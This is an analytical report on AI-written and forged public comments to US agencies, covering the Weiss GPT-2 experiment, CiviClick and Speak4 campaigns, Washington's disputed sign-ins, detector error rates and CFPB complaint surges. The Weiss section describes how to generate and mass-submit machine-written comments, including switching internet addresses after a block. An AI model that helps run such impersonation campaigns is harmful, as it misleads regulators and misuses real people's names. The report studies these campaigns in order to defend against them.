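| Recommendation 2021-1 | Group them with software and consider posting one example | Flag them or store them separately | Put an anonymised copy in the docket |
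| White House statement, 2024 | Software that groups copies | A captcha on Regulations.gov | A working group in which agencies share advice |
| The two bills | Label them, with the option of posting one example and the number received | Check that a person submitted the comment, and write a policy | No provision |

Neither bill would require an agency to ask whether the person named on a comment had approved it. This is the most surprising gap in the table, given how many real people's names the broadband industry's contractors misused in 2017. A lead generator's employee who typed in a stolen name would pass the bills' test, because a human submitted the comment. The test might have caused more trouble for the student who used automated software to send 7.7 million comments.

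The captcha that Regulations.gov was using in 2024 makes it harder for software to submit comments, but it would do little to stop AI-written text, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a letter and paste it into the form.

The bills define a computer-generated comment as one whose substance is produced primarily by software "rather than by a human being". If a wheelchair user gives a chatbot notes on inaccessible bathrooms and it writes the comment, the user has supplied the substance, so the comment presumably wouldn't count as computer-generated. It would count if the user had asked the chatbot to think of objections. The distinction is sensible, but an agency cannot apply it by reading the two comments, because they might be equally fluent and detailed.

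Both bills mostly concern labelling and display. Each states that it is not meant to discourage mass comments, which it calls "a vital part of the regulatory process", and that it would not affect how an agency considers them.

The House Oversight Committee had H.R. 9643 on its agenda for 22 July 2026. Even if the bill had become law that day, the White House budget office would have had until March 2027 to issue guidance. Agencies would then have had until July 2027 to write their policies on computer-generated comments and until January 2028 to update their websites. A GAO report on how to identify such comments, and how common they are, would have been due in July 2028, a year after the deadline for the policies.

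### How an agency reads 300,000 comments

An agency that receives a mass comment campaign can save a lot of time by following these steps:

1. Software groups comments that are identical or nearly so.
2. Staff read one comment from each group, along with any passages that individual senders added, and all the comments that match no others.
3. The agency posts either every comment or one example from each group, preferably with the number received.
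4. The final rule summarises the significant arguments and answers each of them once, however many people made it.

Software often finds near-duplicates by comparing short runs of words. A letter of 200 words contains 198 overlapping sequences of three words. If a supporter changes one word in the middle, three of those sequences change. The two versions share 195 of 201 distinct sequences, a similarity of 97%, so the software groups them together. If a chatbot rewrites the whole letter, the two versions may share hardly any sequences, even though they make the same argument.

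Revesz reported that one agency used a tool of this kind to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At six minutes per comment, 15 people working 40 hours a week could read those in five weeks. If all 300,000 had been different, the same people would have needed 50 weeks.

The Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent each mass-comment campaign. Its proposal on which waters federal law protects had received 121,798 comments when the comment period closed in October 2026, and the agency had posted 2,095 of them, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The posted comments included 47 representative letters, which probably account for much of the gap.

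Posting a single example of a letter makes a docket easier for outsiders to search, but people who signed the letter may look for their own comment and not find it. If the agency also states how many copies it received, signers know that it at least counted theirs. Readers can also see how large the campaign was, though its size has no legal weight.

### The tax agency's 44,821 comments

GAO's July 2026 audit shows that the IRS had adopted little of this advice. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicate comments, but it bought the software to help with lawsuits and uses it only on proposals it expects someone to challenge in court. Officials could recall using it on about five proposed rules. The IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, proposed 236 tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026. Even when officials expected a lawsuit, they sometimes found it quicker to sort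 comments by hand, because using the software required uploading the comments and setting up accounts first.

They did use it on the 2023 proposal about digital assets, which has 44,821 posted comments. The software found duplicates and helped sort comments by how closely they addressed the proposal. Some commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear.

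The IRS received another 29,989 comments on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, after interest groups gave their members templates. Software that detects near-duplicate comments works much better on a campaign like that than on one in which each supporter uses a chatbot.

The agency's rulemaking handbook mentions neither mass campaigns nor AI, and officials had no fixed threshold for treating comments as a mass campaign. They told GAO that the number of comments received does not change their legal duties, which include considering every unique comment.

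That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it means the work grows with the number of unique texts. If 10,000 supporters sign one letter, the IRS has one letter to consider, but if each of them asks a chatbot to write one, the IRS has 10,000 and no software or policy for dealing with them.

GAO recommended that the Treasury adopt a policy for identifying, recording and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury rejected this and three of GAO's five other recommendations. It argued that its existing guidelines drew on extensive experience with mass comments and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the Treasury's handbook gave no specific guidance on mass comments.

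Some evidence supports the Treasury's position, since neither large docket substantially delayed the final rule. But the IRS may have fewer staff available to handle the next flood of comments. A policy could set out when to use the software, who reads the comments it cannot group, and how to record the result, all without relying on AI detection.

Two of the other rejected recommendations concerned public hearings, which are much harder to flood than a web form. The IRS held 80 hearings between March 2017 and February 2026. At one that the auditors attended in July 2025, two people spoke, and officials asked them follow-up questions. A few questions can reveal much more than a fluent letter about whether someone understands the subject. Remote speakers could take part only by telephone. The IRS made no recording or transcript, so a point made only at a hearing may get lost, though the agency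 encourages speakers to send their comments in writing as well.

### The counter that anyone could change

Until September 2026, anyone could add almost a million comments to the public total on Regulations.gov with a single submission. Commenters who uploaded an attachment had to say whether it represented several people or organisations. Anyone who said yes could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the "comments received" figure without checking it (Marcum and Haddad).

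The researchers tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

They made the flaw public in July 2026, while reporters were citing 500,000 comments on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The docket now shows 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. The headline figure was about three times too high, though the lower figure still shows strong public interest.

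The question on the form was presumably meant to keep a petition with 20,000 signatures from counting as one comment. The Administrative Conference had encouraged agencies to accept one submission with many signatures in place of many identical letters. But the site accepted whatever number the sender entered, so a sender could report a false total without supplying that many names or letters.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Six days later it changed the label to make clear that the count includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows 1,037,743 comments received.

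To see whether others had used the flaw, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus Canada aircraft, which showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Such orders usually draw a handful of comments. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted.

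The researchers could not prove that anyone had inflated those totals, but they could think of no other explanation. If someone did, it's hard to see what they hoped to gain from an aircraft maintenance order. Whoever did it may have been testing the form or may have made a mistake.

The fix took about two months from publication, which was quick compared with most of the defences in this history. It was also unusually complete, because the agency only had to remove a box from a form. But it corrects only how comments are counted, so someone who submits 50,000 separate comments under invented names still adds 50,000 to the total.

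### Agencies that use AI to read comments

Some agencies now use AI to analyze the comments they receive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies commenters as for, against or neutral on a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from a Bloomberg report excerpted in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website.

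An April 2025 White House memorandum told agencies to expand their use of AI, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Uptake is uneven even within the Treasury. The department has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the repeal documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). But the auditors found that the IRS, which is part of the Treasury, had no AI system for analysing comments on tax rules.

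Unlike older software, language models can match letters that make the same argument in different words, so they could group comments that a chatbot has rewritten. They could also group too much. Suppose 5,000 people write that a rule would hurt small airports, and one of them adds that the required equipment does not work below -30°C. A model might file all 5,000 under "burden on small airports", which would hide the one fact that the agency has to answer.

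Sorting comments by sentiment is less useful. Agencies are supposed to respond to arguments, and mass campaigns can most easily fake the number of comments for or against a rule. That number could warn officials of unexpected resistance, but they would need to know that the comments came from real people.

The legal risk comes from agencies' duty to give reasons, which also makes it dangerous to discard comments. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. A court reviewing a rule will ask why the agency rejected an objection. If a model judged the objection insignificant, officials may be unable to say why, because it is generally impossible to trace how most current systems reach a conclusion. IRS lawyers told the auditors that they would have to assess whether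 AI analysis of comments met the law's requirements before using it.

The risk is probably smaller when AI only sorts comments and a person reads them afterwards than when AI also writes the replies. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a housing agency that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the replies, with an official checking each draft. The agency might seem more attentive than ever because it could answer more people individually and in more detail, even though nobody there may have read even the best comments in full.

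One objection is that officials already often ignore comments, because they become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it. Aida answers that having to write a defence can still change someone's mind. A junior employee told to rebut a criticism may come to agree with it, whereas a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is much less likely to object.

It is unclear how often writing a reply changes an official's mind, but AI-written replies would be a problem even if it never did. Courts treat a detailed written answer as evidence that the agency thought about the comment, and that evidence was worth something partly because the answer took effort to write. AI reduces that effort, so it weakens the evidence, just as it weakens a long letter as evidence that a citizen cares.

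Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI to handle comments, and perhaps which models and instructions they used. Disclosure would let a court see whether the agency had told the software to reject the comments, though it would not prove that anyone had read them.

### The Administrative Conference returns to the subject

The 2021 recommendation was written before ordinary people had access to AI writing tools. It treats a comment as computer-generated when software both writes and submits it, so the category excludes a letter that a citizen drafts with a chatbot and submits personally.

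In April 2026 the Conference announced a new project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of AI and outside contractors. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) lists the maximum fee for the project's consultants as $25,000.

On 26 October 2026, the Conference asked for public comments, due by 28 December. PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* lists the request among current notices. The consultants will present their work to the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. The earlier date is ten years after the FCC's net neutrality vote and five years after the release of ChatGPT.

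## AI-written comments, from a 2019 experiment to the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used a language model to write more than half of the comments on a federal health proposal. Idaho wanted permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and the federal agency that oversees Medicaid was taking comments on its website. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes the procedure:

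1. He downloaded 18,896 comments that people had filed on similar proposals from 17 other states, and changed the names of states, cities and governors to Idaho's.
2. He used these comments to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.
3. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that made most sense.
4. A program on an old laptop opened the comment form, pasted in a comment, pressed the button, waited for a random time and started again.

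The program filed all 1,001 comments in a little over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments that the agency received. Weiss then told the agency which ones they were and withdrew them. He described himself to the Harvard Gazette (2020) as "a very novice coder".

Weiss paid online workers to sort comments into human-written and machine-written. He kept only the answers of the 108 who had first passed a test with obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The conditions made it fairly easy for machine-written comments to pass as human, because the comments were shorter than 500 characters, Weiss had already thrown out the incoherent half, and the readers were not officials who knew Medicaid.

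The only obstacle Weiss met was a check on the sender. The website stopped accepting connections from his internet address after 897 comments, so he switched to 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and filed the other 104.

Many of the comments contained arguments familiar from other states' proposals, so an agency that answers each argument once would have had little extra work. The invented experiences could do more harm. One comment was written as if by "a social worker for over 35 years" and described families struggling to get their medications. An official might reasonably give weight to that experience, and nothing in the text reveals that the social worker doesn't exist.

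### Machine-written letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, ran a similar test on elected officials. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six subjects, including guns, policing and taxes. The researchers gave some of these letters as examples to GPT-3, the successor to the model Weiss used, and had it write more. They sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

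Legislators answered the two kinds of letter at nearly the same rate. In an article for Brookings, the researchers report a difference of 2% overall and none on three of the six subjects. A reply doesn't show that an office thought hard about the email, since it can send a standard letter. Each legislator also received only four or five emails on average, so the experiment didn't test how an office handles a flood of them.

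Both experiments are now dated. GPT-2 wrote so much nonsense that Weiss had to discard half of what he read, a problem current models don't have. In the real campaigns that followed, people have mostly disputed whether those named on the messages agreed to send them.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have required heat pumps to make up 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

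The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an ordinary agenda item gets fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

Public records later showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used CiviClick to run the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm that works for the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid.

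CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If each email came from a different person, about one in 25 of the people contacted took part. That rate is possible for a list of people who have joined campaigns before, but most of the lead generators in the net neutrality case made similar claims that were false.

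The district's staff were suspicious of the emails. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages under different names had come from a single CiviClick address. The shared address is weaker evidence, because a platform that sends letters for its users might well send them all from one address. According to Planning Magazine, staff also looked at language patterns and metadata.

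They then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the emails were theirs. Five replied, of whom two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

### How little five replies can prove

Three out of five is 60%, but five emails are too few to give a precise estimate for all 20,000. A standard formula for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 88%, which means that between about 4,600 and 17,600 of the emails could have been sent without the named person's knowledge. A more cautious formula widens the range to between 15% and 95%.

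Even these ranges assume that the five who replied were typical of the 172, which is doubtful. Someone angry about a forged letter has more reason to answer than someone who sent a real one and forgot about it. But a person whose out-of-date email address came from a purchased list may never have seen the question. Without that assumption, the share of the 172 who would deny writing their letters could be anything from under 2% (only the three who did) to 99% (everyone except the two who confirmed).

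The district would need about 385 replies to estimate the share to within five percentage points, and at the response rate it got, it would have to write to more than 13,000 people. Telephoning a few hundred randomly chosen senders would probably work better. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending an email, but the Sierra Club had supported the rules, and four more answers hardly narrow the range.

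The district concluded that it could not tell whether the batch as a whole was authentic. That seems right, but three denials out of five are enough to justify a proper investigation.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed to Takemura that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Klink says the campaign informed residents about the rules' high cost and made it easy for them to contact the board. The denial about consent matters much more than the one about AI, because an email sent without the named person's approval is a forgery whether a person or an AI wrote it.

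An investigator with the power to demand CiviClick's records could learn far more than the district's survey did. Records of when and where people signed helped expose the false letters to Texas legislators in 2017. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026. That month, 22 state and local officials made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The district has been considering a secure portal for comments and what Nastri called a "more aggressive" way of checking the ones it already has.

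### Whether the emails decided the vote

In a sponsored article in a trade magazine, Klink said that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The vote was close enough that two members could have reversed it.

But Klink and CiviClick were advertising their services, and the board had many other reasons to hesitate. In the weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor for the region warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Takemura adds that Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to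 object and spread misleading information about the rules. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents there worried about the cost.

A board member who feared a lawsuit and higher bills could have voted no even if no one had sent an email. But 20,000 emails would have made that vote easier to defend. The broadband industry hoped its comments would do the same for the FCC's chairman in 2017.

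### Smaller campaigns in the Bay Area and North Carolina

A second air agency, in the San Francisco Bay Area, was considering a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 emails urging the agency to study the costs further came from a software company that uses AI. The company's client was the Bay Area Council, a business association. The Sierra Club (2026) identifies the platform as Speak4 and says an industry coalition backed by the Council ran the campaign. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent the emails.

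One person spending six minutes on each email could read all 85 in little more than a working day, so the emails did not burden the staff. They could still give a false impression of local opinion. The small number also made them easier to check. The ten denials mean that at least 12% of the emails were false. No one has reached as firm a finding about the 20,000 sent to the South Coast district.

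Green found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not say what the money was for. The payment came after the emails, which Takemura dates to 2025, but the Council was still campaigning against the rule at the time.

The effect on the rule is unclear. In spring 2026 the agency's staff recommended delaying it by a year. Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement from a group that supports the rule, reports that the board decided on 13 May to move forward.

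In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to the constituents who appeared to have written them. According to a 2025 E&E News report, which Takemura summarises, those constituents had not sent the emails and had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Replying to a message is a decent check on the sender's identity as long as the reply goes to an address that the official already has or can find independently, since a forger who supplies the return address can also answer the reply.

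### Washington State's 37,000 disputed sign-ins

In February 2026 the Washington State legislature considered a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Anyone could register a position on the bill by entering a name, contact details and a choice of "pro" or "con" in an online form, and written testimony was optional. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* reports that Victoria Hunt, a senator who had co-sponsored the bill, was signed in as "con". A union leader who supported the tax found that somebody had signed him in against it at 4:32 one morning.

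The figure of 37,000 fakes that later circulated comes from *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names*, a statement by Invest in Washington Now, which campaigned for the tax. The group counted 15,573 duplicate sign-ins for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, 37,824 in all, but had confirmed just over 100 impersonations. A duplicate name is much weaker evidence of fraud than a person who denies signing. The group conceded that some duplicates might be common names like John Smith, and some people may have pressed the button twice. But it also found names that appeared 50 or even 100 times, which neither explanation covers.

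GeekWire reports that the group suspected automation, partly because many sign-ins came within seconds of each other. That is weak evidence with so many people signing in. If 100,000 sign-ins arrived evenly over five days, there would be one about every four seconds. Close timing would be stronger evidence among the sign-ins under impersonated people's names, since there were only about a hundred such people.

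Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) attributes the comments to AI, and Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, says the campaign was apparently the first to use an AI-backed system. But the evidence the group published consists of repeated names and sign-ins at odd hours. A "con" sign-in requires no prose, so a simple script with a list of names could have produced the fakes without a language model. The form had a captcha, but somebody got the false names past it, perhaps by hand.

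Removing every duplicate would not have changed which side was ahead. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* gives the totals:

| Hearing | "Con" sign-ins | "Con" without any duplicates | Other sign-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | Over 61,000 | About 45,000 | About 19,000 "pro" |
| House | Over 100,000 | About 78,000 | Under 10,000 "pro" or "other" |

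The third column assumes that all the duplicates were "con", though a Republican leader said both sides had some. Removing duplicates also wouldn't remove a false name that appeared only once. KUOW also points out that sign-ins are a better measure of how well interest groups organise than of public opinion. The Senate passed the bill despite the sign-ins.

The House clerk confirmed an investigation and promised to improve the system. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that nearly 200 people had contacted the committee's chair about false sign-ins, and that her staff then looked for duplicates with an ordinary keyboard search. The chair told those responsible, in a statement published by the Washington House Democrats (2026), that they had "called into question every sign in on this bill", including those of tens of thousands of people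 who may sincerely have opposed the tax.

### How well detectors work

Software that claims to recognise AI-written text has an uneven record on web pages. The detector that Graphite used in 2025 wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles. In 2026 the free detector that He and Govindan used missed every site they made with the newest models, though a commercial one made no mistakes on their sample.

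Many public comments are only a few sentences long, which gives a detector less text to analyze. A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence that a detector is accurate. To be reasonably sure that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human-written comments, an agency would need to test it on about 3,000 of them without a single mistake.

Suppose a docket contains 100,000 different comments and a detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones. The table shows how many people's comments it would wrongly flag as AI-written at a false positive rate of 1% and at Graphite's 4.2%.

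| AI-written comments in the docket | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged at 1% | Wrongly flagged at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 4,158 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 3,780 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 2,100 |

When AI-written comments are rare, even the better detector is wrong about more than half of the comments it flags. Most of its flags are correct when such comments are common, but it still flags hundreds of people who wrote every word themselves. The net neutrality docket held roughly four million comments that were not fake, so a 1% error rate would have affected about 40,000 of them. Form letters make the number of errors less predictable, because a detector gives every identical copy the same result. Misclassifying the most common letter in that docket would have flagged 2.8 million comments.

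The errors would probably also affect some writers more than others. A detector that treats formal, correct English as a sign of AI may be more likely to wrongly flag careful writers than sloppy ones.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a docket AI wrote. An agency can measure a detector's error rate on its own comments from before ChatGPT, as the Columbia researchers did with spam. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written comments, catches 90% of AI-written ones and flags 12% of a new docket, the estimated AI share is

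(0.12 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.124, or about 12%.

This estimate doesn't involve accusing anyone in particular, and the errors in each direction largely cancel out. Its weak point is the 90% figure, which can drop sharply when a new model comes out, as it did for the free detector.

### Why "AI-written" does not mean "fake"

For each case, the table shows what is known about who wrote the messages and whether the people named on them agreed. It includes the 2023 tax proposal on digital assets for comparison.

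| Case | Did AI write the messages? | Did the supposed senders agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Yes | No, Weiss's program invented them |
| Digital assets, 2023 | Some, according to the senders | Presumably, since they said so themselves |
| Southern California, 2025 | Disputed | Two said yes, three said no, the rest are unknown |
| Bay Area, 2025 | Unclear, though the platform offers AI | At least ten said no |
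| North Carolina, 2025 | Unclear | At least two said no |
| Washington State, 2026 | Most needed no writing | Over 100 said no |

Only the Idaho comments were certainly both AI-written and fake, and they were an experiment. Some people who commented on digital assets used AI to express views that were apparently their own, and a rule against AI-written text would have blocked their comments. Every confirmed forgery in the recent campaigns was discovered without judging the prose. Either somebody asked the supposed sender, or the supposed sender noticed the entry.

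### What agencies take from comments, and what models leave out

An agency can also ask whether a comment contains useful information, whoever wrote it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026), the largest study of that question, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. About 72% of the comments went to the FCC.

The researchers first grouped near-identical comments so that mass campaigns would not overwhelm the rest. They then used language models to split each rule into provisions and each comment into claims, and to match the claims to the provisions. This let them check whether a commenter's suggestion had appeared in the final rule.

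The final rule directly used the wording of 10.8% of comments on provisions that the agency modified, and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in the agency's own words. For provisions that the agency added, those shares were 26% and 32%.

These percentages don't apply to all comments. Of the proposed provisions that the researchers could trace to a final rule, agencies left about 80,000 unchanged and modified about 12,000. Matching wording also doesn't prove that a particular comment caused the change, since several commenters may suggest the same phrase, or the agency may have already thought of it. People who reviewed a sample of the cases the software labelled as direct borrowing agreed with 80% of the labels. Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that a specific suggestion can change a rule, so it matters if one is lost in a flood of comments.

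Spangher and colleagues then tested whether language models could produce the kind of feedback that agencies receive. They gave several models the proposed rules from 558 dockets, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. For most of the models and prompts, only 18–30% of the claims matched one that a person had made, while writing style matched in 65–82% of cases.

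The differences followed a pattern. The table compares GPT-5 mini, one of the models in the test, with people.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Draw on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The models also commented on 78–99% of the proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on fewer than half. Most of the models produced comments that agreed more with government and industry commenters than with labour unions. Telling a model to write in a particular role, such as a union representative, changed the stance of its comments more than the arguments in them.

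More than half of the models' claims were about the same topics as real comments but made a point that no human commenter had raised, and some of those points may have been good. People commenting on the same rule also make different points, so nobody should expect all of the models' claims to match a human comment.

The newest model in the test was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best, and the researchers ran it with its reasoning turned down, so later models may do better. A more important limit is that the models weren't given a real commenter's position and first-hand facts. A trade association using a model would tell it which side to take and supply figures from its members, and a nurse might describe what happened on a particular ward. The low match rate therefore applies to comments written from the proposal alone, or at best with a general role and a few borrowed facts.

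A campaign that asks a chatbot for 10,000 different letters against a rule is in roughly that position. The letters would probably be fluent and varied but contain little the agency could use. An official who reads for specific facts, such as a cost, a measurement or a conflict with another law, could put most of them aside without deciding who wrote them. This approach would not catch a letter with an invented fact, like the one from Weiss's social worker. To catch it, the agency has to check the fact, which takes longer than reading the letter.

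## Real people using AI to write complaints, bug reports and applications

Asking supposed senders whether they wrote a message can expose forgeries, but in many recent floods the senders are real and would say yes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which a public service received more requests, or more complicated ones, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed this to AI. In most cases, ordinary people were writing in good faith, but a few involved organised campaigns or fraud, such as AI-generated medical certificates for disability benefits in Brazil.

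The researchers found that requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. The collection can't show that AI caused any of these surges, and some began before ChatGPT's release.

### Complaints about credit reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about financial companies and forwards them to the company for an answer. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase by September 2026 but gives no starting date. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) has the agency's own totals:

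| Year | Complaints | Multiple of the 2019 total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | 1 |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 18.8 |

Complaints quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. But they had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot explain the whole trend.

In 2025, 88% of complaints to the CFPB concerned credit reporting, mainly the files lenders check before approving a loan. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the business. Of the complaints the CFPB sent to companies, 97% went out within a day, so the companies did most of the extra reading.

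Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated AI's share of the writing in 687,241 complaints in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. Their estimate was about 1.5% before ChatGPT, which reflects false positives. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023, but to only 17.7% a year later.

The estimated number of AI-assisted complaints is too small to explain the growth up to 2024. At 17.7% of that year's complaints, it comes to about 564,000. The annual total had grown by almost 2.2 million since 2021, so AI would account for about a quarter of the increase even if nobody would have sent those complaints without it. The true share of AI-assisted complaints could be higher, because the method may miss text from newer models. A chatbot can also prompt a complaint without writing it, by telling people that they have a right to complain. The estimate also doesn't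 cover 2025, when the total doubled again.

Chen attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI, while the CFPB, in its annual report, blames "bad actors" who use it to send duplicate and baseless complaints. Neither gives a figure for AI's share. In a later statement, the CFPB also named credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and new businesses that try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate information. Jim McCarthy, who designed the complaints database, pointed instead to social media scams and news coverage of the agency's lawsuits, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*.

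State complaint rates also suggest that AI is only part of the explanation. Georgia's residents sent about 22 times as many complaints per person in 2025 as Vermont's, although people in both states can use the same chatbots. Differences in debt may explain some of the gap, and credit repair firms may have more customers in some states than in others.

### How many of the complaints were genuine

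In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them, because they suspected fraud. One credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. It may have received far more fraud than its competitors, but the CFPB says that companies used the return categories differently. Companies returned another 63,200 complaints because an unauthorised third party was involved. If all the complaints returned for these two reasons were improper, about 91% of those the CFPB sent to companies would still remain.

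Many of the remaining complaints got results. The three big companies gave relief other than money, such as correcting a file, in more than 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Relief grew more slowly than complaints, so the average complaint probably got weaker. The companies may also have deleted some accurate entries because they could not verify them. Even so, these figures don't suggest that most of the complaints were junk.

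A complaint that fails may still be valid. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained that a fraudulent account was still on their credit report. Equifax provided relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not.

### What the CFPB changed

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added warnings to its online complaint form. People with a credit reporting complaint must first dispute the error with the company and then wait 45 days, according to Banking Dive. If the company reports that they skipped the dispute, the CFPB will stop processing the complaint. The agency now also requires anyone who opens an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It tells third parties to disclose their involvement.

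The phone check makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, and disclosure could help distinguish a credit repair firm from a daughter helping her father. The waiting period is less well targeted. It is a bigger obstacle for someone who needs a mortgage next month and can't wait 45 days than for a credit repair firm, which can wait that long for each customer and can produce dispute letters as easily as complaints.

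National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that the new steps will deter older people and low-income families with real complaints. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that the warnings also go to people whose complaints aren't about credit reports. Trade groups have also suggested monitoring or restricting repeated use of the same IP address, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. A strict limit would shut out people who share a computer at a public library.

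The new steps have not ended the flood of complaints. In November, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that complaints were up and fewer consumers were getting relief. Cuts at the CFPB may have contributed to the fall in relief, so the fall is weak evidence about the warnings.

In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints. It argued that the texts were of little use to the public and could unfairly harm companies' reputations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). Pluta (2026), a former director of the complaints office, argues in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* that the decision hurts consumers. Ending publication will make it much harder for outside researchers to measure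 how many new complaints AI helped to write.
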